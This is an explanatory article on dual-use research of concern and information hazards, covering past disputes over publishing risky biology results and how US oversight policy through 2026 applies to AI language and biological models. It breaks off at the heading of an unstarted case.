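# Dual-use research of concern and the publication of AI-generated biological knowledge

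## What are dual-use research of concern and information hazards?

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but other people could use it to cause harm. For example, research on how a virus passes between hosts helps vaccine designers, but it could also help someone start an outbreak deliberately. Nearly all biology is dual-use in this loose sense, so governments and journals have tried to define the small part that calls for extra care, which they call dual-use research of concern (DURC). The related idea of an information hazard comes from philosophy and covers harm from any true information, whether or not a scientist produced it.

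Biosafety means preventing accidents, such as a laboratory leak. Biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse, and DURC is mainly a biosecurity idea.

### The 2024 definition

The usual reference point for dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the United States Government's (2024) May policy on how agencies and universities should oversee risky work with biological agents and toxins. It defines DURC as life-sciences research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could misapply "to do harm with no, or only minor, modification". The misuse must also "pose a significant threat with potential consequences" for public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, military materiel, or national security. This definition is still a useful introduction to the concept,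 although a policy dated 20 July 2026 has since replaced the 2024 one, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

A dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". In guidance released with the policy, the United States Government (2024) explained that the odds need not be better than even. If experts think that an influenza experiment will most probably weaken the virus, but see a real chance that it will make the virus spread more easily, the experiment still goes to review. Results that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely fall outside the definition, though if one occurs, the scientists should stop and report it. The lead scientist makes the first assessment and has to consider what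 colleagues would probably think, but does not have to poll them. This leaves a good deal to the judgment of one person with an interest in the answer, although a committee at the institution checks any project that the scientist flags.

The words "no, or only minor, modification" separate results that someone could misuse more or less as they stand from results that would first need further scientific advances. Read strictly, the phrase concerns changes to the result itself. Under the United States Government's guidance, reviewers should also consider how much technical skill the misuse would take, whether the equipment is expensive or hard to obtain, and whether the result would make misuse easier for an unsophisticated actor. They should also consider whether the result is dangerous only in combination with other knowledge, and whether that knowledge is readily available. The guidance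 treats new discoveries and new syntheses of existing information as equally novel, and both as more worrying than facts anyone can easily find. A new compilation of old facts can therefore weigh against a project, which matters for AI systems because they compile such facts very easily.

"Significant threat" sets the scale of harm, and it is the loosest part of the definition. Reviewers judge it qualitatively, considering how many people, animals or plants the misuse could hurt, how many sectors of society it would affect, and whether it would cause panic or a costly response. Effective drugs and vaccines lower the concern if they are widely available, so a result could count as DURC today and stop counting once a good vaccine is available.

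Federal oversight covered only part of the research that met the definition of DURC. The project also had to involve an agent or toxin from a set list, and scientists had to be able to reasonably anticipate one of nine experimental outcomes, such as greater transmissibility. A separate, stricter category covered pathogens that research had made more capable of causing a pandemic, where the main worry is that the organism itself could escape or be released deliberately. An earlier version of the rules listed 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment. Several speakers in the US National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) called that version too broad, because it covered some harmless work on listed agents, and too narrow, because it missed some potentially harmful work outside the list.

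### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the more general term "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition sets no threshold of severity, and Bostrom's examples range from weapons blueprints to film spoilers. He does not try to assess how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

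Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form in which the information is conveyed. Four of these forms matter for biology. To illustrate them, suppose a bakery depends on one famous loaf and a rival wants to copy it, so the only harm at stake is lost sales.

- A *data hazard* lies in specific details. Here it is the recipe card, with its weights, times and temperatures. Bostrom's own examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
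- An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea without the details. The rival learns only that the crust depends on steam in the oven, and a competent baker can work out the rest. Sometimes the bare news that a thing is possible is enough to set others trying, as Bostrom remarks of the nuclear bomb.
- An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to a fact that is already public. The recipe appeared decades ago in a cookbook with a thousand others, and a newspaper columnist now mentions the page.
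- A *template hazard* lies in an example that people can imitate. The rival works a month of shifts at the bakery and copies the way the staff run the morning, none of which anyone has written down.

People dismiss the attention hazard more often than the others, on the ground that the facts were already public. Bostrom replies that anyone who wants to do harm must search through countless methods, most of them poor, and that pointing out the few potent ones saves a great deal of work. He also warns that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

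### How the two ideas differ

DURC is a label for a research project that a scientist proposes and an institution reviews. The label applies from the proposal through the communication of the results. An information hazard can arise from any true statement, whether it comes from a virologist, a journalist, a hobbyist or a piece of software.

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) and information hazards are different categories, and neither fully includes the other. A project may count as DURC because of a product, such as a modified organism in a locked freezer, that readers of the eventual paper could not obtain. An information hazard may arise without any research, for example when a blogger gathers old papers on one page. Most information hazards are far from catastrophic.

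*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes the term "information hazard of concern" to join the two concepts. The paper is a technical note from RAND, an American policy research institute, and has not been peer reviewed. An information hazard of concern is an information hazard that meets the DURC threshold, meaning that someone could misapply it with little or no modification and that the threat would be significant, with "broad potential consequences" for the same things the DURC definition lists. RAND added the word "broad".

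Atanda and colleagues call their definition synonymous with that of DURC, but the two are not quite the same. Theirs leaves out products and technologies, and it does not require the information to come from life-sciences research. The second change makes the term useful, because one can then ask the DURC question about a single paragraph or a chatbot's answer without first tying it to a research project. They made this change because the existing frameworks centre on listed agents, and RAND, whose staff work on subjects such as AI in biology, needed a broader test for its own publications. They pair the test with a method of scoring probability and impact.

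### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what one person can write down and another can use by reading it. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing, and written instructions convey it poorly. A bread recipe is explicit knowledge, while knowing from the feel of the dough that it needs another ten minutes is tacit. A biologist's tacit knowledge includes seeing that a culture looks unhealthy, or guessing why a procedure that worked last week failed today.

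Publication rules can restrict only explicit knowledge, and their effect depends on the knowledge and skills the reader already has. Withholding a single detail may stop a skilled reader who lacks it, while a novice with the complete text may still fail in the laboratory. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the National Academies' record of an April 2025 workshop, reports that participants thought AI had opened biological design to people without deep expertise, but that physically producing a harmful agent still typically took specialised knowledge, resources and access to a laboratory.

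The boundary between the two kinds of knowledge is not fixed. Laboratories write down their tricks and film their procedures, and an experienced tutor can pass on part of a skill by answering questions when the work goes wrong. How far an AI system can act as such a tutor is an empirical question.

### Two kinds of AI system

A large language model is an AI system trained mainly on text. It answers questions, summarises documents and draws up plans, in biology as in any other subject. The help it offers a would-be misuser is mostly with explicit knowledge, which it can find, organise and explain at the right level.

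A biological model is trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs molecules. According to the National Academies' record of the workshop, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology described three such tools for proteins. RFdiffusion generates new protein structures, ProteinMPNN proposes a chain of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that should fold into a given structure, and RoseTTAFold predicts the structure from the chain. Researchers filter the output and test the remaining candidates in the laboratory, which can lead to new antibodies and vaccine designs. Stuart said the tools do well when the task is simple and examples are plentiful. As of April 2025, she said, they could not be used for something as complex as making a highly transmissible virus, because the data were lacking.

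Language models and biological models overlap in practice, because a language model can operate a biological model and explain its output. The terms are also used inconsistently, and Stuart showed a figure that lists language models among "AI-enabled biological tools".

The difference between language models and biological models still matters for what counts as information. A language model that correctly reports a published finding passes on true information. A biological model produces designs that, in Stuart's account, are only hypotheses on a computer until someone makes them. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it fits these designs awkwardly. A claim that a molecule will have a certain effect is an information hazard only if it is true, and often nobody can tell without an experiment. A language model's confident mistake is not an information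 hazard under this definition, though it may hurt somebody.

### Four ways of publishing AI-generated biology

Publication used to mean a paper in a journal, and the rules developed around that. By 2017 the National Academies had noted that much DURC policy focused on formal publication, while results also spread through conferences, blogs and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). AI adds more routes, such as code repositories and online access to models, both of which co-chair Alex John London counted as dissemination at the 2025 workshop. The National Academies' account extends the term to any method of making outputs available to others, "intentionally or unintentionally". By that definition, four different acts can count as publishing AI-generated biology.

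| Form | What the recipient gets | Who receives it | Can the publisher withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to one user | Text that fits a particular question | One person at a time | No, but the company can refuse the next request |
| A released model | The means of producing new answers or designs | Anyone, with open weights; otherwise the users whom the developer admits | Not with open weights; otherwise yes |
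| A paper reporting AI designs | A fixed set of results, often with data and code | Any reader | No |
| A report on what a model can do | A claim about capability, with evidence | Any reader | No |

An answer to one user looks least like publishing, since no editor or outside reviewer sees it first, and ordinarily only the user and the company can check it afterwards. But the same system may give similar answers to thousands of people, so the company's decision about which questions to refuse works much like an editorial policy. Where the underlying facts are public, the danger comes from how the answer selects and arranges them, which makes it mainly an attention hazard.

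The DURC definition, which includes "products, or technologies", fits a released model better than Bostrom's does, because a model produces statements but is not itself true or false. If a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download its trained parameters and run or alter it. A developer can instead keep the parameters and let people use the model online, which allows the developer to close an account or change the safeguards later. In either case, the model's stated purpose is a weak guide to its risk. The National Academies report that participants at the 2025 workshop compared general-purpose biological models to a 3D printer, which can produce guns whatever its maker intended. Many participants also stressed that release is immediately global and permanent, which applies most to open weights.

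A paper reporting AI designs is closest to what the older rules were written to cover, because its contents are fixed and reviewers can read them before anyone else does. It matters a lot whether the scientists have tested the designs, since a paper that shows which candidates worked saves readers from having to filter them. Stuart suggested weighing a design's proposed function together with how easily and accurately someone could make the physical product. Most journals also require authors to release their models or code along with the results, as Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out at the same workshop. Deciding to publish a paper can therefore also mean deciding to release a model.

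A report on what a model can do can be an information hazard even if it contains no usable biology. A company might state that its system helped beginners through a difficult laboratory task without saying which task. Readers would still learn that such help exists and where to look for it, which makes the report both an idea hazard and an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms. But governments and outside scientists need the same report to judge the danger. Bostrom described this problem in defensive work generally, where the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

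## What happened when biologists tried to withhold results before?

Since 2001, biologists, editors and governments have argued several times about whether to publish a result that looked dangerous. Most of these results eventually came out in full, sometimes after months of delay, so the disputes are only a partial test of withholding. They do show who made the decisions, how late, and on what evidence.

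### Mousepox and the Fink report

In 2001 Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia published an unexpected result from research on controlling mouse populations. A mousepox virus they had modified killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting fear that someone could make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus in a similar way.

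Nobody withheld the results in this case, although several people had the chance. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, two committees reviewed the proposal before the experiment, one at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and one that advised the government on genetic modification. The researchers told them that a virus lethal to the mice was possible but unlikely, and neither committee raised concerns beyond routine containment. After the experiment, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues, including the smallpox experts Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The head of CSIRO then asked the Australian government, which did not object, and the *Journal of Virology* published the paper in February 2001.

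Accounts differ on why the government agreed. The Federation of American Scientists says the government agreed because the work did not violate the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, a test that almost any research with a peaceful purpose would pass. Lewis and colleagues give the more substantial reason that another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger.

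Some experts credit the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, because it suggested that a vaccine alone might not be enough. It is unclear how much the paper would have helped an attacker. Two other Australian scientists argued that the result was predictable, and Jackson himself pointed to four earlier papers on a comparable effect in a related virus. Much of the hazard may therefore have come from the publicity, which makes it what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper in a *New Scientist* interview on another subject, and the magazine prepared its own story, which Jackson thought sensational.

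The US National Research Council addressed the general problem in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018) explains that "dual use" had traditionally meant goods with both civilian and military uses. The Fink committee gave the phrase its present meaning in biology and named seven classes of experiment that needed review: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, make it more transmissible, change which hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or make an agent easier to use as a weapon. The mousepox result fits the first class.

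The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, built on this work and helped establish the DURC label, according to Gillum, Knight and Vogel in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025). The label had little effect at first. Imperiale and Casadevall, two scientists who had served on the board, wrote in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the field largely ignored dual use until the influenza dispute of 2011.

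### The milk paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University submitted a paper to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that modeled a botulinum attack on the American milk supply. After the journal had accepted the paper, an official at the Department of Health and Human Services asked it not to publish. The government could not require this, so the decision was left to the editors. They held the paper for about a month, met government officials, and then published it in full, with an editorial by the academy's president, Bruce Alberts, defending the decision.

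The disputed research was done entirely by calculation, so there was no organism to secure. No attack of this kind is publicly known to have followed. It is also hard to tell how much the paper, rather than existing worries about food security, improved the protection of milk.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) modified the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Before their experiments, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Lewis and colleagues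 recount that Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had advised on it. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The government asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts that autumn. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH announced the advice on 20 December 2011, in a statement reproduced in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). HHS passed it to the authors and editors as a non-binding request. Under American policy since 1985, the government does not restrict the reporting of research it funds unless it has classified the work or a statute applies, as the National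 Academies noted in 2017.

Members of the board explained their unanimous recommendation in *Science* on 31 January 2012, calling it unprecedented in the life sciences. They feared that the details could help a person, group or government cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They thought governments could start preparing knowing only that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so in Bostrom's terms they accepted an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard.

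The plan depended on getting the withheld details to people who needed them, such as scientists monitoring wild bird flu for dangerous changes. NIH said in December that the government was working on a secure way to do this, but none existed yet. Meanwhile, the journals voluntarily held the papers back, and on 20 January the researchers announced a 60-day pause in this line of experiments.

#### The meeting in Geneva

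The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, where they read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. The WHO's report, also reproduced by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, records a consensus that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Health agencies needed the findings soon, and nobody could quickly build a lawful system for sending confidential details to laboratories in many countries. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the editors had removed, since the methods were not new. According to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012), the group preferred to publish the complete papers later rather than partial versions sooner, to allow time for a safety review and for explaining the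 research to the public.

The point about reconstruction is weaker than it looks, because a redaction that a skilled virologist can fill in may still stop someone less skilled. The participants also included people directly involved in the research or its possible publication. The organisers asked participants to find practical solutions and leave the broader social and scientific concerns for another meeting, so they answered a narrower question than the NSABB had.

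The agreement in Geneva was also incomplete. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, reported in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* that Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, did not support full publication. David Fidler, a specialist in international law, observed in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that the meeting had not broken the deadlock because of this disagreement.

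#### The board's second vote

Both authors then revised their manuscripts, and HHS reconvened the NSABB on 29 and 30 March. The members read the new versions, questioned the authors, and considered classified security information and unpublished data on the spread of H5N1. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's paper, the board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

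The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the work in the near term, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. In January, members had written that one team's virus had kept its high lethality, so the board had changed its reading of the experiments as well as the weight it gave to the benefits. The majority also expected the findings to help with surveillance and vaccine planning, and worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding health information from them and would cooperate less.

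To the six dissenters, Fouchier's viruses did appear to spread through the air while remaining as dangerous as the parent strain, and they considered his manuscript "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits of publication. Wild viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, so searching for the published changes could distract from more important ones, and they argued that existing surveillance could not catch a fast-spreading strain in time anyway. Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement because some of the evidence before the board was secret.

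The majority kept one limit, which was that Fouchier should not add information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. If he did, the board would want to reconsider the question.

On 19 April, Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the HHS Secretary agreed with the board. The Dutch government was reviewing Fouchier's work separately, and Lewis and colleagues note that it tried to use export controls. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to the timeline by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council. Both journals printed the revised papers with their data and methods. In practice, the December advice delayed Kawaoka's paper by about four and a half months and Fouchier's by about six, and led to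 some rewriting.

According to the National Academies, Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the NSABB, told a 2025 workshop that the journals, authors and NIH had not heeded the board's first recommendation. The recommendation was ultimately not followed, but the journals did wait before publishing, and the board changed its advice before NIH endorsed publication.

It is still unclear who was right. Demonstrating the promised benefit would require a case in which health officials recognised a dangerous strain because of these papers and acted in time. Writing six years after the papers appeared, Lewis and colleagues cited no such case and no case of misuse, and they considered the arguments largely unresolved.

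### The botulinum toxin that seemed new

In 2013 a group of scientists reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins did not neutralise. This time, according to Lewis and colleagues, the scientists themselves asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* for permission to publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, because the sequence might make the toxin easier to obtain. The journal agreed, citing the lack of an antitoxin.

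The researchers later shared strains of the bacterium with other laboratories, whose results contradicted both claims. In 2016, Susan Maslanka and colleagues reported in the same journal that the toxin resembled a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, so the journal no longer had its reason for withholding the sequence.

Lewis and colleagues think that the secrecy probably reduced the number of groups able to check the finding and work on treatments. They do not measure the delay, and outside checking remained possible because strains were shared. Still, the case exposes a weakness of withholding, because the decision rested on a scientific claim that other scientists could not fully test without the withheld data. Keim, in a commentary on the later results, defended efforts to reduce dual-use risk but called it unethical to impede competing researchers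 for personal, professional or commercial reasons.

The case for secrecy might have been stronger if the stakes had been higher. Lewis and colleagues judge that, at worst, this toxin could become a new weapon of terror rather than cause a global catastrophe, since even states have struggled to spread toxins widely enough to cause mass casualties. They consider the mousepox finding more serious because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could spread by itself.

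### Late review and the missing channel

In the milk, H5N1 and botulinum disputes, the argument over security came after the scientists had finished the work and wanted to publish. By then many influenza researchers had seen the H5N1 papers, and the biodefence expert Richard Ebright told Scientific American that restricting them would achieve little. The NSABB agreed that reviewers should look for dual-use problems early in a project. At the 2025 workshop, Imperiale called the publication stage "way too late".

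Lewis and colleagues point out that a late attempt at secrecy can add to the hazard, because a public quarrel over a paper draws the kind of attention that Bostrom warned about. But earlier review does not help if the reviewers are not considering misuse. The two Australian committees knew before the mousepox experiment that it could produce a lethal virus. They were considering the experiment's risks to people and the environment, and neither raised the possible misuse of the result.

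The other recurring problem was that there was no agreed way to share sensitive details with only some people. Both sides of the divided NSABB wanted one in March 2012, and the board urged the government to create it quickly. Five years later, the National Academies still found no agreed approach to publishing DURC findings. By then, *Nature* had decided against redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, asked who would hold the data, who would choose the recipients, and how a university could keep such a file confidential.

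There was no channel for sharing the H5N1 results selectively, so the choice was nearly between publishing them for everyone and for almost no one. The rejection of redaction in 2012 is therefore little evidence of how well selective sharing would work if the arrangements were in place beforehand, as they were for a 2025 protein-design paper in *Science*.

The lack of any known attack based on these papers is weak evidence that publishing them was safe. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing the H5N1 papers had added a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse each year. Most people would consider that risk intolerable, yet the chance of seeing no catastrophe in the 14 years since 2012 would still be about 87% (0.99^14), so the absence of one does little to rule out such a risk. A failed attempt might also never become public.

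The record is also incomplete because it includes only results that people heard about. Lewis and colleagues mention stories that circulated after the mousepox paper about researchers who got a worrying result, threw out their virus stocks and never published it. If those stories are true, they are the clearest cases of withholding, but nobody can count them or say what they prevented.

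## Do the research rules cover biology done by AI?

In the United States, the rules on dangerous biology apply to AI mainly when a federally funded scientist plans to make something that a computer designed. The current policy does not prohibit research done entirely by computer (in silico research) unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The policy normally does not cover a company whose chatbot answers questions about biology.

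The H5N1 papers were reviewed late, but the newer American rules put most of the checking before the work starts, when a scientist applies for funding. This suits laboratory research, where the dangerous step is an experiment that reviewers can stop. A project to build an AI model may have no such step, and the most important decision may be whether to release the finished model.

### American policy from 2012 to 2025

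The first government-wide policy came out in March 2012, while the H5N1 papers were still in dispute. It required federal agencies to check the research they funded for projects that matched its lists of agents and experiments. A 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to find and manage such projects themselves. In 2017 the White House added guidance on research that might create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and the government then ended a three-year pause in funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

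The May 2024 policy combined and replaced all of these, according to an NIH notice to the scientists it funds. NIH projects in the stricter category, for enhanced pandemic pathogens, also needed approval from a committee of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to COGR, an association of American research institutions.

The binding parts of the 2024 policy concerned physical agents and toxins. For computational research, the policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee work that could produce a model that directly enabled someone to design a dangerous new agent. A university that ignored this recommendation faced no penalty.

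The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern such as China and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most of it is harmless. On 8 May, Schor told NIH's own scientists in *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that the order superseded NIH's implementation of the 2024 policy. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would terminate or suspend projects.

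The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement arrived more than ten months late.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The United States Government (2026) dated its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research 20 July and released it on 28 July. The phrase "dual-use research of concern" appears in it only in the names of older policies. The central category is now dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which has two parts. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

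1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it or making a vaccine less effective
3. making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or helping it escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

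A footnote puts mirror organisms under the first outcome. These are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the list is old and resembles the Fink report of 2004. The list is slightly broader than the one in the executive order, whose sixth outcome covered only human hosts. NIH's *Implementation Update* reproduced the order's list in May 2025.

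The policy sorts research into four groups, two of which depend on where the work takes place or who does it.

| Research | Test | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of a listed outcome, and could have grave consequences | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Could potentially have a listed outcome, and could have grave consequences | Allowed only after an independent body reviews the project |
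| Involving a country or entity of concern | Takes place in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad under an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Could reasonably threaten health, safety, the economy or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

The boundary between the prohibited and "potential" groups is vague. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", the same test as in 2024. It does not say how much more likely the outcome must be before the risk is "substantial" and the funding unlawful. Another footnote complicates the ban by telling reviewers to weigh a project's possible contribution to drugs and vaccines against its possible harm. Two careful reviewers could therefore place the same experiment in different groups.

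The biggest change is that the new policy does not depend on a list of agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the approach as centred on the potential consequences of the research. This matters for AI because a newly designed organism would not be on any list. Under the 2026 policy, a proposal to make one goes through the same tests as a proposal to modify a known virus. But institutions must evaluate all their life-sciences research, much of it harmless, and some microbiologists object to that burden.

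### Who reviews a project

The lead scientist still makes the first decision. Before applying for federal money, the scientist must determine whether the proposal is, might be, or is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to the answer in writing. If there is a concern, the scientist and a committee at the institution write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A separate official certifies each of the institution's applications for federal funding.

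The funding agency then checks the attestation and looks for dangerous projects that the scientist missed. If the agency is considering a "potential" project, the scientist and the committee must write a full assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it stays outside the prohibited group. The plan may also cover cybersecurity, access to the laboratory and the handling of information.

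These documents go to an independent third-party review body, which serves all the agencies. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days if practicable, or within 30 days for an expedited review in a declared emergency or a case critical to national security. The agency makes the final decision. The policy is unclear about whether an agency could fund a project against the body's advice.

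The review body is independent of the applicants but less clearly so of the government, since the funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it. The policy lists more than a dozen kinds of expertise the body should have, including microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. AI and computational biology are not on the list, though the body may add other fields.

Oversight continues after the grant is awarded. The institution's committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work turns out to be potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to 25% of the attestations in which scientists reported no concern, which partly addresses the worry that scientists have a stake in what they report.

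If a scientist or institution violates the rules, the government can revoke current funding and bar the offender from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, and it may treat one scientist's violation as the institution's. This can happen even when a scientist fails to recognise an unexpected dangerous result. Grant agreements must also describe compliance as "material" to the government's payment decisions. Mondaq warns that this could expose institutions to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for government money.

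### What happens at publication

The policy's publication rules are much weaker, and it gives no official the power to stop a paper. If a journal advises authors to disclose covered research in their cover letters, they must describe their precautions, any conditions their grant places on information, and the status of their committee's review. The policy also suggests that journals consider a special procedure for "potential" research and that editors consider stricter review than usual.

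Two other provisions could have more effect. First, a project's risk plan may require the scientists to alert a journal before they submit a manuscript or to limit what they share, and these requirements then become conditions of the grant. The funder and the scientists would agree on them before there was a result, which did not happen with H5N1. Second, institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the safety and security of research. That could cover a lot, but the policy does not specify who decides.

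ASPR, the part of HHS responsible for preparedness, states on its web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research or its publication. Read together, the page and the policy leave most decisions about a finished paper to its authors, their institutions and the journals, as was the case in 2012.

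### Information hazards and the computational exemption

The policy treats information as a possible source of harm. It defines "significant negative societal consequences" as substantial damage to areas such as public health, farming, the economy or national security, and adds that the effects "could include an information hazard". It also requires lead scientists to consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they classify a proposal, but it does not define these two kinds of risk or "information hazard".

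Yet the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including work that uses models or software to "design novel forms of biological agents". A detailed design for a dangerous organism is one of the clearest examples of an information hazard, at least if it would work.

Applying the tests in order reconciles the two parts. Both gain-of-function categories require research "with a biological agent", which the policy defines as a microorganism, a toxin or other infectious material, or a component of one, whether natural, engineered or synthesised. A computer file does not obviously fit this definition. If it does not, reviewers never assess its consequences, and the reference to information hazards matters only for laboratory projects, such as an experiment whose organism stays safely in a freezer while the published paper enables someone else to make another.

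This reading makes the policy consistent, but it oddly treats the same information differently depending on how it was found. Suppose a laboratory finds a dangerous design by experiment and an AI model finds the same design by calculation. A reader could do the same harm with either result, but only the laboratory's project needs review, because only the laboratory handled an organism.

Research that the policy doesn't prohibit can still be subject to some of its requirements. The policy requires funded institutions to evaluate all their life-sciences research against its categories, and its definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. A computational biologist seeking a federal grant therefore apparently has to make the same written attestation as a virologist. In most cases the answer would be simple, but the scientist would still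 have to consider the informational risks, and could conclude that they were serious without having to do anything further.

The only firm limit on computational work is on foreign involvement, and it applies regardless of what the research is about. Federal money can support an American team designing new viruses on a computer, but not a harmless study of crop proteins in a country of concern. This makes sense as a rule about sharing technology with rivals, but it does little to separate dangerous biology from safe biology.

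### Four cases

#### A chatbot summarises published papers

Suppose a student uses a commercial chatbot to summarise 20 papers on how a virus spreads. Nobody has to review the summary under the policy, even if it would help an attacker more than any of the papers. The policy applies to federal funding agencies, scientists who receive or seek federal life-sciences money, and institutions that receive it. The student is not proposing research, and the company is not using a federal grant to answer. Any duty on the company would come from laws on AI developers or from its own rules.

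The result changes little if a federally funded professor uses the chatbot to write a review article. Her university may have to evaluate the project as life-sciences research, but it involves no biological agent. The 2024 guidance at least treated a new synthesis of existing information as equal in novelty to a discovery, but the 2026 policy has no equivalent.

#### A university releases a biological model

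A university has used a federal grant to train a model on viral sequences and wants to release it with open weights. The computational exemption mentions the development of "computational models and software", so the grant is lawful. The policy does not require anyone to test the model for dangerous abilities before release, or to check who downloads it.

The university would still have to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and someone could argue that this includes the model's parameters. Export controls, which restrict the transfer of some technologies abroad, also remain in force. Neither provision is a review of biological models, and the university would probably be the first to judge whether a release would violate either one.

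Foreign involvement could change the answer. If a co-developer works at an institution of concern abroad, the rule prohibits federal funding, even if the model is harmless. But the rule doesn't restrict who may use an open model once it is released. If the university develops the model alone and that institution downloads it the next day, the research has not involved the institution in any ordinary sense.

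#### A team wants to build an AI-designed agent

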